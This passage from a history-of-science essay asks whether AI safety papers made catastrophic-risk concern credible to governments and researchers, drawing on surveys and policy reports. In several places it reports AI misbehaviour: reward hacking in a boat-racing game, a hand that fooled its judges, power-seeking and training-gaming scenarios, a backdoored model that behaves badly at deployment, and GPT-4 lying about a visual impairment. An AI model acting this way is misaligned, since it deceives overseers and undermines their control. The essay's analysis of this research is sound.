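None of the report's more than 50 references names NIPS, ICML or ICLR as the place of publication. One is a paper on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a neural network. ICLR had accepted it in 2015, but the entry gives only the preprint's address. On racial bias, the report relied on a ProPublica news investigation into software that some American judges used to predict reoffending. Officials evidently valued specific, clearly explained examples and paid little attention to which venue had accepted them. The list also includes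 a survey of expert opinion that Bostrom co-wrote, but not *Superintelligence*.

NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, went further in the research plan that accompanied the report. Its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* called for more investment in AI safety and cited four works in support, none of them from a leading machine learning conference. Two were preprints: *Concrete Problems* and the research agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, which had also appeared in *AI Magazine*. The others were an article in a computing magazine by Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, both former presidents of the AAAI, and a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from general AI, published in the physics journal *Physica Scripta*.

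The plan's passage on long-term safety considers software that rewrites itself, the starting point for Good's intelligence explosion. It calls for research on confining such systems during testing, teaching them their users' values, and designing values that "are provably resistant to self-modification". These topics are much closer to the futurists' concerns than anything in *Concrete Problems*, and the passage cites no source. Somebody had brought the ideas to the planners' attention, apparently without needing the authority of a mainstream venue.

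By 2023 the UK government was willing to discuss catastrophic risks from AI openly. Before the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park that November, its paper *Frontier AI* described how people might lose control of advanced AI, with possibly permanent and catastrophic results. It called this risk "hotly disputed" and noted that many experts thought it very unlikely. The eight named experts who had commented on the paper included Bengio and Christiano, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about such forecasts.

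The notes to the paper's account of current AI cite both academic work and company documents, such as OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's product announcements. They usually give an author, title and year but no venue. The paper that introduced GPT-3 won a best paper award at NeurIPS in 2020, but its entry doesn't show that NeurIPS accepted it. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* says that the government also drew on intelligence assessments, which no conference could review. For the annex *Future risks of frontier AI*, the government's science office, GO-Science, consulted experts and did desk research between April and September 2023.

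Published research still supplied some of the evidence. The UK paper argued that AI systems might pursue goals their designers did not intend, and noted that researchers had seen many examples in the lab. Safety researchers had been publishing such examples since OpenAI reported that an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon to collect points instead of finishing the race. An official can understand an example like this without knowing whether it passed peer review, and it is better evidence than a philosopher's thought experiment.

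According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries attending agreed a declaration recognising the need for joint action on safety. The declaration was not binding, so the countries had reached high-level agreement without setting any rules.

The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for governments that Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to its second full edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations backed it. That edition cites peer-reviewed papers, preprints and company reports. An interim edition in May 2024 explained that not all its sources were peer-reviewed because the field moves so quickly, and that the writers looked for other signs of quality, such as clearly described methods. The first full edition, in January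 2025, marked references from AI companies with an asterisk. Governments that use the report are mostly trusting Bengio and his colleagues to tell good research from bad, wherever it was published.

### Influence by other routes

If officials rarely noticed where a paper had appeared, the papers may have mattered less than their authors' connections. Campos and Schiff describe how the movement concerned with extreme AI risk shifted from its academic beginnings to seeking influence through industry and policymaking. Open Philanthropy had given about $330 million to the field by 2023 and rapidly increased its spending on policy after ChatGPT appeared. Amodei and Christiano both attended OpenAI's founding dinner, and each later led its safety team. The 2023 statement on extinction made news largely because the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. A small group of colleagues and donors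 with contacts like these might have reached the same officials without having any papers accepted.

Critics can also object to such influence however the group acquired it. Campos and Schiff describe the movement as led by an elite and dependent on a few wealthy donors, with little of the public membership that environmental and animal welfare campaigns have. Its close ties to AI companies may make its organisations reluctant to fund anything that seems too hostile to those companies. An official who consults ten advisers doesn't get ten independent opinions if the advisers share a funder and learned their views from one another.

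One reply is that the connections and the papers were never fully separate. Campos and Schiff themselves say that OpenAI's early emphasis on empirical research helped bring safety into mainstream academia, and they name *Concrete Problems* as a leading example. The White House report quoted that paper only months after Open Philanthropy made AI a priority, so the paper's influence did not depend on most of the later spending. But four of its authors were already friends and advisers of Open Philanthropy, so the 2016 example does not clearly show what papers could achieve without connections.

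Access also did not guarantee agreement. In 2016 the White House quoted the paper at length but set superintelligence aside, and in 2023 the UK government included a prominent sceptic among its reviewers and recorded the dispute. A group that controlled the outcome would presumably have got clearer endorsements. Campos and Schiff also note that researchers in AI ethics, who study problems such as bias and surveillance, have won long sections in most government strategies on AI. Their success suggests that researchers can influence policy without close ties to people worried about extinction, though it helped that journalists could already document the harms they studied.

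Christiano's career shows how hard it is to separate the influence of published papers from that of jobs and contacts. After leaving OpenAI, he founded a research centre that incubated an organisation for testing companies' AI systems. He commented on the Bletchley paper, and in April 2024 the US government made him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. Officials may have known him through his papers, his time at OpenAI or his contacts. Even if his papers were not the reason officials considered him, they probably made the appointment easier to defend.

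## Making the subject safe to discuss

The researchers who kept to short-term issues at the 2016 White House workshops may have thought the long-term danger was nonsense, or they may have thought it unwise to mention in front of colleagues. An outsider can't easily tell which, but papers can do much more to reduce the fear of raising the subject than to overcome disbelief.

### Two causes of silence

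Some researchers keep quiet because they think the concern is foolish or premature. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) list their reasons in *AI Risk Skepticism*: superintelligence is centuries away, nobody understands intelligence well enough to prepare for it, or other problems are more urgent. Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars is an objection of this kind, as is computer scientist Michael Littman's comparison of designing safeguards for general AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars.

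These researchers sincerely don't share the concern, so a more respectable way to express it is no use to them. Only arguments or evidence could change what they say. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who regard most of the sceptics' reasons as mistakes, answer the claim that safety work is impossible today by pointing to the many publications safety researchers have produced. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks there is nothing to work on, but the number of publications can't settle Littman's doubt that the work would suit machines nobody has built yet.

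Other researchers share the concern but believe their colleagues think it is foolish. In the extreme case, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most people in a group privately hold a view but wrongly think the others reject it. They take each other's silence for disagreement, so they stay silent too.

A paper could help these researchers even if it taught them nothing new about AI and persuaded no sceptics. A doctoral student who would be embarrassed to bring up human extinction over lunch can mention a NIPS paper on reward hacking and see how people react. If a colleague admits to being worried too, both learn that someone else in the field shares their concern.

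### A model of who speaks first

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model in 1978 that shows how such a silence can break or persist. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the model works equally well for ten researchers who are all privately worried about AI. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak before that person will. Suppose the thresholds run from 0 to 9, one for each researcher. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks first. The one with threshold 1 then joins in, which is enough for the one with threshold 2, and eventually all ten have spoken.

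If the researcher with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first researcher would still speak, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to speak. This group has almost the same opinions and courage as the original one, but only one of its members speaks up instead of all of them.

Suppose a respectable paper makes the subject a little safer to discuss and lowers every threshold above zero by one. The table shows the result for three groups in which only one person was speaking before the paper.

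| Group | Thresholds before the paper | Speakers before | Thresholds after the paper | Speakers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |
| Wide gap | 0, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 0, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 |
| Six researchers who think the concern foolish | 0, 2, 2, 3 and six who never speak | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 2 and six who never speak | 4 |

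In the group with a small gap, the paper only needed to lower one person's threshold from 2 to 1. In the group with a wide gap, the paper made nine people somewhat braver but had no visible effect. A second or third paper might still succeed there, so an early lack of results doesn't prove the effort was wasted. In the last group, all four worried researchers end up speaking, and the other six have no reason to join them.

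A paper can also help by adding its author to the people who have spoken. If the group with a small gap counts an outside author, the two researchers with thresholds of 2 hear two voices and speak up too, even though their thresholds haven't changed. But the author only counts if readers recognise that the paper expresses concern about catastrophe, and they may not if it never mentions catastrophe. The paper might even do harm, because if the one researcher who was speaking openly switches to the safer topic of robots and vases, no one in the group is left talking about catastrophe.

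Real researchers don't simply count how many others have spoken up, as this model assumes. A remark by a famous professor probably matters more than the same remark by ten students, which is a reason to recruit senior authors, as Amodei and Olah did for *Concrete Problems*. Still, the model explains why public silence is poor evidence of private opinion. It also suggests that it will be hard to tell afterwards what ended the silence, because the last small push will get the credit even if it worked only because earlier ones had lowered the thresholds.

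### What people could not say in 2014

In a filmed conversation among Anthropic's founders, one remembered that in 2014 "there were just some things you couldn't say". Another, who had come to AI from physics, thought AI researchers had been "psychologically damaged by the AI winter". The AI winters were periods, in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, when funders lost patience with the field after its promoters promised too much. According to this founder, the experience left researchers feeling that ambitious ideas were not allowed. That feeling also discouraged talk of safety, because people have to believe that AI could become very powerful before they worry about what it might do.

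If the founder is right, the power of future AI was as awkward to discuss as the danger. Papers about clumsy cleaning robots do little to change that, since the robots aren't powerful. Evidence that AI was improving quickly would do more. The founders recalled that OpenAI's safety team had worked on scaling, the study of how systems improve as they get larger, partly because its members thought forecasts would help people take them and safety seriously. This work was also an attempt to gain credibility through research, but of a different kind than *Concrete Problems* had proposed.

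One of the founders said that a cautious scientist can either take the possible harms of an invention seriously or consider it arrogant to suppose that the invention will work. The founder thought the second kind of caution had dominated the field, and compared the field to physics in 1939, when Enrico Fermi resisted the idea of a nuclear bomb because it seemed crazy, while Leo Szilard and Edward Teller took it seriously because they were worried.

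Memories of the AI winters also help explain why some sceptics complain that talk of superintelligence endangers the field's funding. Such talk might frighten the public and governments into cutting support, or raise expectations that the field would then disappoint, as it had before. Someone who believes this has a reason to discourage colleagues from discussing catastrophe, even colleagues who are probably right to worry. Ordinary technical papers are less open to the complaint because they make modest claims and bring in grants of their own.

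It's less clear that the papers ended the stigma. The founder who remembered 2014 blamed risk-averse institutions throughout academia, said industrial labs had copied their attitude, and thought the field had not escaped it until about 2022, six years after *Concrete Problems* and the year ChatGPT came out. The founders said they had helped shift opinion on safety by "constant publishing", though one pointed out that public feeling about AI had also changed dramatically. One of them had learned to distrust apparent agreement, calling it "herding behavior masquerading as maturity and sophistication" that could change overnight. The threshold model predicts such sudden changes. But these are the memories of people who bet against the old consensus and did very well out of it, so they may exaggerate how strong it was.

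### What researchers say in surveys

An anonymous survey is a better guide to private opinion, since nobody has to speak in front of colleagues. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 survey. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) repeated most of the 2016 questions, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) described a much larger survey from October 2023. Grace ran the fourth in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed its results as coming soon.

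The surveys asked people to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also said whether society should give AI safety research more or less priority than it did at the time.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
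|---|---|---|---|
| Where respondents had published | NIPS and ICML | NeurIPS and ICML | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and three other AI venues |
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | About 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Wanted more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Number who answered that question | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
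| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |

The shares of respondents who wanted more safety research come from the version of the 2022 and 2023 results that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. They differ by a percentage point from the originally reported figures of 48 per cent for 2016 and 69 per cent for 2022. The 2016 paper gave only the median probability for an extremely bad outcome, so it doesn't show how many people put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

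The 2016 median means that at least half the people who answered that question put the chance of something like extinction at 5 per cent or more. They answered in May and June 2016, around the time of the White House workshops and before *Concrete Problems* could have had much effect. This fits the idea that researchers had worries they didn't mention in public.

But respondents who gave a percentage weren't necessarily worried, and many may never have thought about the question before the survey. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question included examples of other unlikely events. In 2022, AI Impacts asked one random group about the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and another about the chance that this would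 happen because humans couldn't control AI. The median answer was 5 per cent for the first question and 10 per cent for the second, even though the second outcome is part of the first and so can't be more likely.

The clearest change is the rise in support for safety research, from 49 to 68 per cent between 2016 and 2022. Samples of this size would rarely produce such a large difference by chance. Almost all of the increase was in the share who wanted "much more" priority, which rose from 14 to 33 per cent, while the share who wanted "more" stayed at 35. The timing fits the credibility rationale quite well, because the survey closed in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and support barely changed in the following year.

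But respondents could support safety research without fearing catastrophe, because the survey's examples of it included making algorithms easier to understand and studying how the public could benefit from AI, as well as work on long-term existential risks. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change. In 2022, 58 per cent of respondents said the problem in Russell's argument about machines with the wrong goals was very important or among the most important in the field. Only 27 per cent thought it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems, and 40 per cent thought it less valuable.

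The share of surveyed researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 per cent between 2022 and 2023, although public discussion of extinction became much more common over that year. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but this probably doesn't explain the fall, since its NeurIPS and ICML authors had very similar opinions to the rest. Answers to direct questions about extinction hardly changed. Private worry therefore doesn't have to rise with open discussion, and less stigma could even lower the average if it makes less worried researchers more willing to answer.

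Another survey complicates the trend. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, whose median probability for an extremely bad outcome was only 2 per cent. The researchers had reworded many of the questions, so the dip may not reflect a real change in opinion.

Most people who received the surveys didn't reply. In the very unlikely case that every non-respondent in 2023 would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 per cent, the true share putting it at 10 per cent or more would be about 6 per cent instead of 38. Grace and her colleagues kept the invitations vague so that worried people wouldn't be especially keen to take part, and offered $50. They found no sign of a large bias when they checked, but the views of the 85 per cent who didn't reply are still unknown.

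None of this shows whether the papers changed anyone's mind. The surveys didn't compare researchers who had read safety papers with similar researchers who hadn't. Each survey also had different respondents, and the field grew so fast that many of those who answered in 2022 may not yet have been researchers in 2016. Older researchers could have kept their opinions while more concerned newcomers joined them. AI also changed greatly in those six years, and a researcher who saw language models learn to write essays might have decided that safety mattered without reading any safety papers.

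The surveys also don't directly measure fear of colleagues. A good test would be to ask researchers how worried they are and how worried they think their colleagues are, then compare the guesses with the colleagues' actual answers. The closest question in 2023 was how far people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstandings of AI research. About 55 per cent of respondents said almost entirely or to a large extent. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents had the general public in mind. If so, many researchers take the subject seriously but think most people who worry about it are confused, and they might well hesitate to sound like those people.

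### Private conversations and a test of essays

*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports on conversations that Vael Gates, who was not an AI researcher, had with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and all but five of the researchers came from lists of NeurIPS and ICML papers. Gates asked them what they thought of the argument that very intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 called the argument valid. Many researchers were therefore willing to express a view that they supposedly couldn't, although some of the 55 also raised objections to it.

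The interviews also suggest that many researchers were silent because they hadn't come across the subject, not because they had rejected it or were afraid to discuss it. Six years after *Concrete Problems*, about three-quarters of those interviewed had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment, the usual name for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Karnofsky had found something similar in his conversations in 2016. A paper at a conference they already attend could introduce these people to the subject, which is a simpler benefit than credibility.

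Gates asked some of the researchers whether they might work on alignment. Of the 55 with a recorded answer, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those said they would need to learn more or have a specific research question or some incentive. Others wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first. Published papers can supply research questions and examples, so this is decent support for writing them. But Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them, so 13 out of 55 probably overstates the interest in the field.

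Five or six months later, 51 per cent of the participants said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. Those are impressive results for an hour's conversation, even allowing for politeness towards the person asking. They also show that papers are not the only way to persuade researchers. In a private talk, a researcher can raise objections and admit doubts with no colleagues listening, so the talk can work even while the stigma remains.

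For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns then gave about 28 randomly chosen NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR authors eight written and recorded introductions to AI safety, in a fixed order. The participants rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The overall favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, on how AI systems can change in kind as they grow. The least popular was a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI, and an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard came second to last.

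In their comments, participants wanted empirical evidence and to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk. Gates and Burns concluded that safety advocates should write more technical introductions, lists of problems that researchers could start on immediately, and published papers to send to people. Amodei and Olah had made a similar decision in 2016.

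So few people took part that small differences in the ranking mean little, and Steinhardt's average of 5.7 for liking was only slightly above the 5.4 of the next most popular piece. The participants also knew who had written each piece, so they may have been rating the authors' reputations. Reputation can't be the whole explanation, because Paul Christiano, who co-wrote both *Concrete Problems* and the 2017 paper on human preferences, came sixth out of eight.

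Readers discussing *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* on the forum LessWrong raised a more serious problem. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so participants may have liked them because there was little to dispute. Gates and Burns had asked whether participants agreed with each piece, but not how far it had changed their minds. A bland article could score well on agreement without making anyone more willing to discuss catastrophe. Another reader replied that a gentle start might still lead people to the harder arguments months later. That is possible, but the test couldn't detect it.

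The second-place result is harder to explain by blandness, because the piece was a talk by Gates almost entirely about alignment and existential risk. Participants knew that Gates was running the survey, which may have helped, though they criticised the talk freely. Gates described what the 97 researchers had said in their interviews, so the audience heard, perhaps for the first time, how many of their colleagues took the danger seriously. People who are waiting for others to speak first need that information, and it didn't come from a peer-reviewed paper.

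## Whether respect for the papers reached the concern behind them

The researchers who liked Steinhardt's posts could enjoy them without deciding anything about extinction, and the safety papers may have succeeded in the same limited way. The credibility rationale depends most on carry-over from respect for the papers to respect for the concern behind them. It could happen in three ways:

- Readers follow the motive. Someone picks up a paper for its method, learns from the introduction why the authors wanted it, and begins to take that reason seriously. Authors would have to state the reason, and some readers who did not share it would later have to endorse it.
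- Authors use their standing. Researchers earn respect with accepted papers and then speak openly about catastrophe. The best evidence would be people who had ignored such warnings before and who gave the papers as their reason for listening now.
- Small failures turn out to be early cases of the large ones. Stronger systems would have to repeat the misbehavior of toy systems in more worrying forms, and doubters would have to change their minds on seeing it.

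### Papers that left out the motive

Few authors stated their motive at any length, which made it hard for readers to follow. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that no technical research agenda they knew of explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. The agendas they compared included *Concrete Problems* and one from MIRI with "superintelligence" in its title, so the claim depends heavily on what counts as "at length". But they would probably have known of a clear counterexample, since Critch worked at the Berkeley centre and David Krueger at Mila, both funded by Open Philanthropy to work on safety.

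They suggested four reasons for the gap. Existential safety involves so many people, present and future, that a single researcher can't easily pursue it. Computer scientists didn't usually write about the harm their inventions might do. Science fiction had popularised the idea first, which put off some academics. And most of the relevant work also applied to smaller problems, so researchers explained it in terms of those problems to keep it concrete.

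Amodei and colleagues had used a present-day example, a cleaning robot, to explain safety problems. Critch and Krueger called this approach "a feature, not a bug", because present-day versions of a problem give people with different concerns something to work on together. But they also give readers enough reason to value a paper without considering the larger concern. Even Critch and Krueger wrote mainly for researchers who already had some interest in the danger, and did not try to persuade anyone that it was likely.

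*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) described a similar gap two years later. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that much safety research aimed to reduce existential risk but that the literature lacked a grounded discussion of it. They proposed an "X-Risk Sheet", a form on which researchers would explain how a safety paper bears on the risk. They also expected good research to make safety concerns normal within the field, and considered such indirect effects essential to reducing risk. That expectation is close to the credibility rationale, but they also wanted researchers to state each paper's connection to the risk explicitly. The form would have had little purpose if readers had already been picking up that connection from ordinary papers.

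*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) described safety workshops as a regular fixture at NeurIPS, ICML and the AAAI's conference, though the researchers involved still faced debates over "when and if their concerns will manifest". Yet the organisers of the ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS 2022, who included Hendrycks, believed that theirs was the first at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risk. They offered $50,000 in prizes to authors who explained how their work related to that risk, as much as they offered for the best papers, presumably because they did not expect many authors to do so unprompted.

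The workshop took place on 9 December, nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so NeurIPS had agreed to host it before the surge of public interest. This is some of the better evidence that years of ordinary safety papers had made the underlying concern easier to raise at a mainstream venue. The prizes also show how separate those papers remained from the concern. The University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop* reported that four Oxford researchers won one best paper award for a way to prevent side effects while still letting an agent finish its task. That description applies to an ordinary robot as well as to a superintelligent machine.

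### A literature that looks like engineering

An outsider who trusted peer review and read the accepted papers might well conclude that safety research had little to do with extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) did almost the same reading for *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 and followed citations from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems*, the Berkeley paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and the agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. They kept 383 papers from nearly 2,800 results and sorted them by the type of risk they addressed.

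The largest of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's eight groups of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behavior by AI systems and included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety naturally extends older safety engineering, such as that for aircraft and medicines. They thought presenting it mainly as an effort to prevent extinction could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public, and make people who doubt the existential risk resist safety measures in general.

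Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method partly explains their result. They searched for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary statistics. They also left out online forums and most preprints, where people worried about catastrophe did much of their writing, and they acknowledged both omissions. The omissions matter less for whether respect for the papers carried over to the concern behind them, because the case for mainstream publishing was about how outsiders would respond to the accepted papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh respected those papers and used them to argue against making existential risk the main way of looking at safety. They wanted research on that risk to continue, but respect for the literature had not made it their central concern.

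But they were arguing against a view they considered widespread, that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. So by 2025 many people did connect the two, even if the accepted papers were not the reason.

### The full argument at ICLR

Reviewers did eventually accept a paper that argued the catastrophic case openly. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which appeared at ICLR, considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Earlier writers had mostly argued that AGI would be dangerous in abstract terms, or had discussed deep learning only informally. Ngo and his co-authors assumed instead that developers would train AGI much as they trained ChatGPT, by having it learn from a huge body of data and then rewarding the behavior that people prefer. They argued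 that three problems could follow:

1. The system learns to exploit its judges' mistakes. If it also understands that it is in training, and what its judges can check, it can misbehave only where it expects nobody to notice.
2. It develops goals of its own that match the reward during training but differ from what people want. For example, it may learn to convince people rather than to tell them the truth.
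3. It seeks power, because money, influence and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. It may behave well in training so that people trust it and deploy it, and stop once good behavior no longer helps.

"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" called deploying power-seeking AGI "an unacceptable risk", even if nobody could predict how such a system would gain control. Readers could not mistake this for a concern about malfunctioning household robots.

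However, the argument became milder before the conference. In August 2022, a forum version, also called *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, warned that without substantial action AGIs "will likely" pursue goals that people would find very undesirable. In the ICLR abstract, they "could learn" to do so. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) kept revising their preprint after the conference. Its abstract mentions irreversible damage to human control over the world, and its main text has a section on how that might happen. The ICLR version leaves this damage out of the abstract and puts the scenarios in an appendix. Reviewers may have preferred it that way, or the authors may have needed the space, since the main text fills all nine pages that ICLR allowed.

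The timing also limits what the acceptance can show. Ngo and his co-authors wrote the argument before ChatGPT, but ICLR published it in 2024, a year after famous scientists began to warn of extinction, and those warnings may have made reviewers more receptive. The earlier safety papers did contribute to the argument itself. It assumes a training method from the 2017 paper on human preferences, and one of its first examples is OpenAI's simulated hand that only seemed to hold the ball.

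### Small failures and large ones

The simulated hand is a good test of whether small failures can stand in for large ones. It fooled its judges without any knowledge that it was being judged. The deceptive system that Ngo and colleagues feared would need to know a good deal about its own situation, so they collected evidence that newer systems were acquiring such knowledge. Earlier language models had given inconclusive results when tested with questions about their own design and training, but GPT-4 answered 85 per cent correctly. It also sorted news articles perfectly by whether they could have been in its original training data. A system would need this kind of ability to behave differently after training, though the test did not show GPT-4 doing that.

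In the later preprint, Ngo and colleagues added a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to behave well during training and badly in deployment, with the date as the cue. The bad behavior often survived safety training in the largest models. This supports the fear that developers would struggle to remove such behavior, but because the researchers trained it in, the experiment is much weaker evidence about whether it would arise by itself.

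Together these results fit the prediction that failures become more worrying as systems improve. They are better evidence for the concern than anything available in 2016. They give less support to the credibility rationale, because such results can persuade people wherever they appear. OpenAI described the boat-racing agent and the simulated hand on its own website, and GPT-4 was a company's product. Critch and Krueger also warned that a safety method could give a false sense of security if it works on today's systems but fails on more powerful ones, as a trip wire might.

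### How Bengio changed his mind

Yoshua Bengio is the best-known convert, and he already knew more about safety research than most of his colleagues. He had signed the 2015 open letter, Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant had supported safety work in his lab, and he had read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023, he wrote that Russell's book had made him more aware of existential risk and that he had followed the argument intellectually. But he had still thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that AI research was on a good course. So he considered it "a good thing that some people studied AI safety" and carried on with his own work.

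Bengio respected the papers, but that respect did not extend to the concern behind them, even though he was unusually well placed to make the connection. The performance of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 changed his mind. He first looked for ChatGPT's failures, and the ones he found suggested to him that it was still a long way from human reasoning. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. By the time he wrote the essay, he was 90 per cent confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. According to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

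Bengio's account counts against the idea that small failures persuade people. He was alarmed by AI systems' successes, while their failures reassured him because they made the systems look incompetent. He recalled that the systems in his own lab had seemed too weak to be a threat. A paper about a robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess may likewise reassure a reader who thinks a stupid machine can't be very dangerous.

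Bengio read more safety research later, once his concern had grown, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He did not name the works he read, so they may have been conference papers, forum posts or both. He thanked Krueger and Sören Mindermann, one of Ngo's co-authors, among others, for help with the essay. Both had connections to Mila, so he had people nearby who had thought about the problem for years. His account is one man's recollection, and people are sometimes wrong about what changed their minds. But he had no obvious reason to play down the influence of safety research, which he now wanted others to take seriously.

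### Who spoke in 2023

What famous researchers were willing to say changed more in 2023 than what most researchers believed. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2023 as in 2016. But in May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Futurism's *Inventor's Remorse* noted that Hinton and Bengio, two of the three scientists often called the godfathers of deep learning, signed it, and that the third, LeCun, did not.

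Hinton and Bengio earned their authority over decades by making neural networks work, not by writing safety papers. Anyone who changed their mind because Hinton did was therefore relying on a scientific reputation that safety papers had not created. Hinton's argument that spring, as Bengio summarised it, also drew little on those papers. He argued that digital systems can copy what they learn to one another far faster than people can, since speech carries only about 39 bits a second, so an AI with human-level intelligence would quickly become superhuman.

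LeCun's refusal shows that better AI systems did not persuade everyone who understood them either, though they may have persuaded Bengio. LeCun had also signed the 2015 letter and had seen the same language models as Hinton and Bengio, yet he regarded the chance of catastrophe as effectively zero.

Research by the companies was another influence. OpenAI reported in 2023 that an early version of GPT-4 had gotten a person to solve an online test designed to keep out robots. During the exchange, the model reasoned that it should not reveal what it was, and it told the person that it had a visual impairment. Someone who had never heard of a safety workshop could see why this was worrying. But the community that produced the papers had also helped produce the companies' tests.

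Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and received 111 replies. About 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 58 per cent had never heard of scalable oversight, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, or knew only the name. Many respondents must therefore have accepted the concern without knowing much about one of the best-known topics in safety research, which suggests that safety papers were not a main source of their concern.

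The same survey shows that respect and belief don't always go together. In it, 43 per cent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent must have thought both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated (77 + 43 − 100). Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about safety research, as we would expect if respect for the papers led to concern about the risks. But this pattern could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and because the survey included a group of professional safety researchers who were both very worried and very well informed. The response rate was only 10 per cent, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

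### If nobody had written the papers

The papers and the rise of language models were linked causes, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the method from the 2017 paper on human preferences, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2023 Christiano defended his work on RLHF in a post called *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One commenter replied that most of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, and guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI development as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. If the commenter was right, a safety paper helped cause the event that alarmed Bengio, though it did so by making AI more impressive rather than by making the worry respectable.

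Another commenter on the post doubted that the 2017 paper had made such a difference. The commenter thought that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and that Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good anyway. Schulman also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, so it is hard to say what a history without the safety papers would leave out. If OpenAI had had the same people but not the papers, it would probably still have released a chatbot that drew worldwide attention, perhaps a little later.

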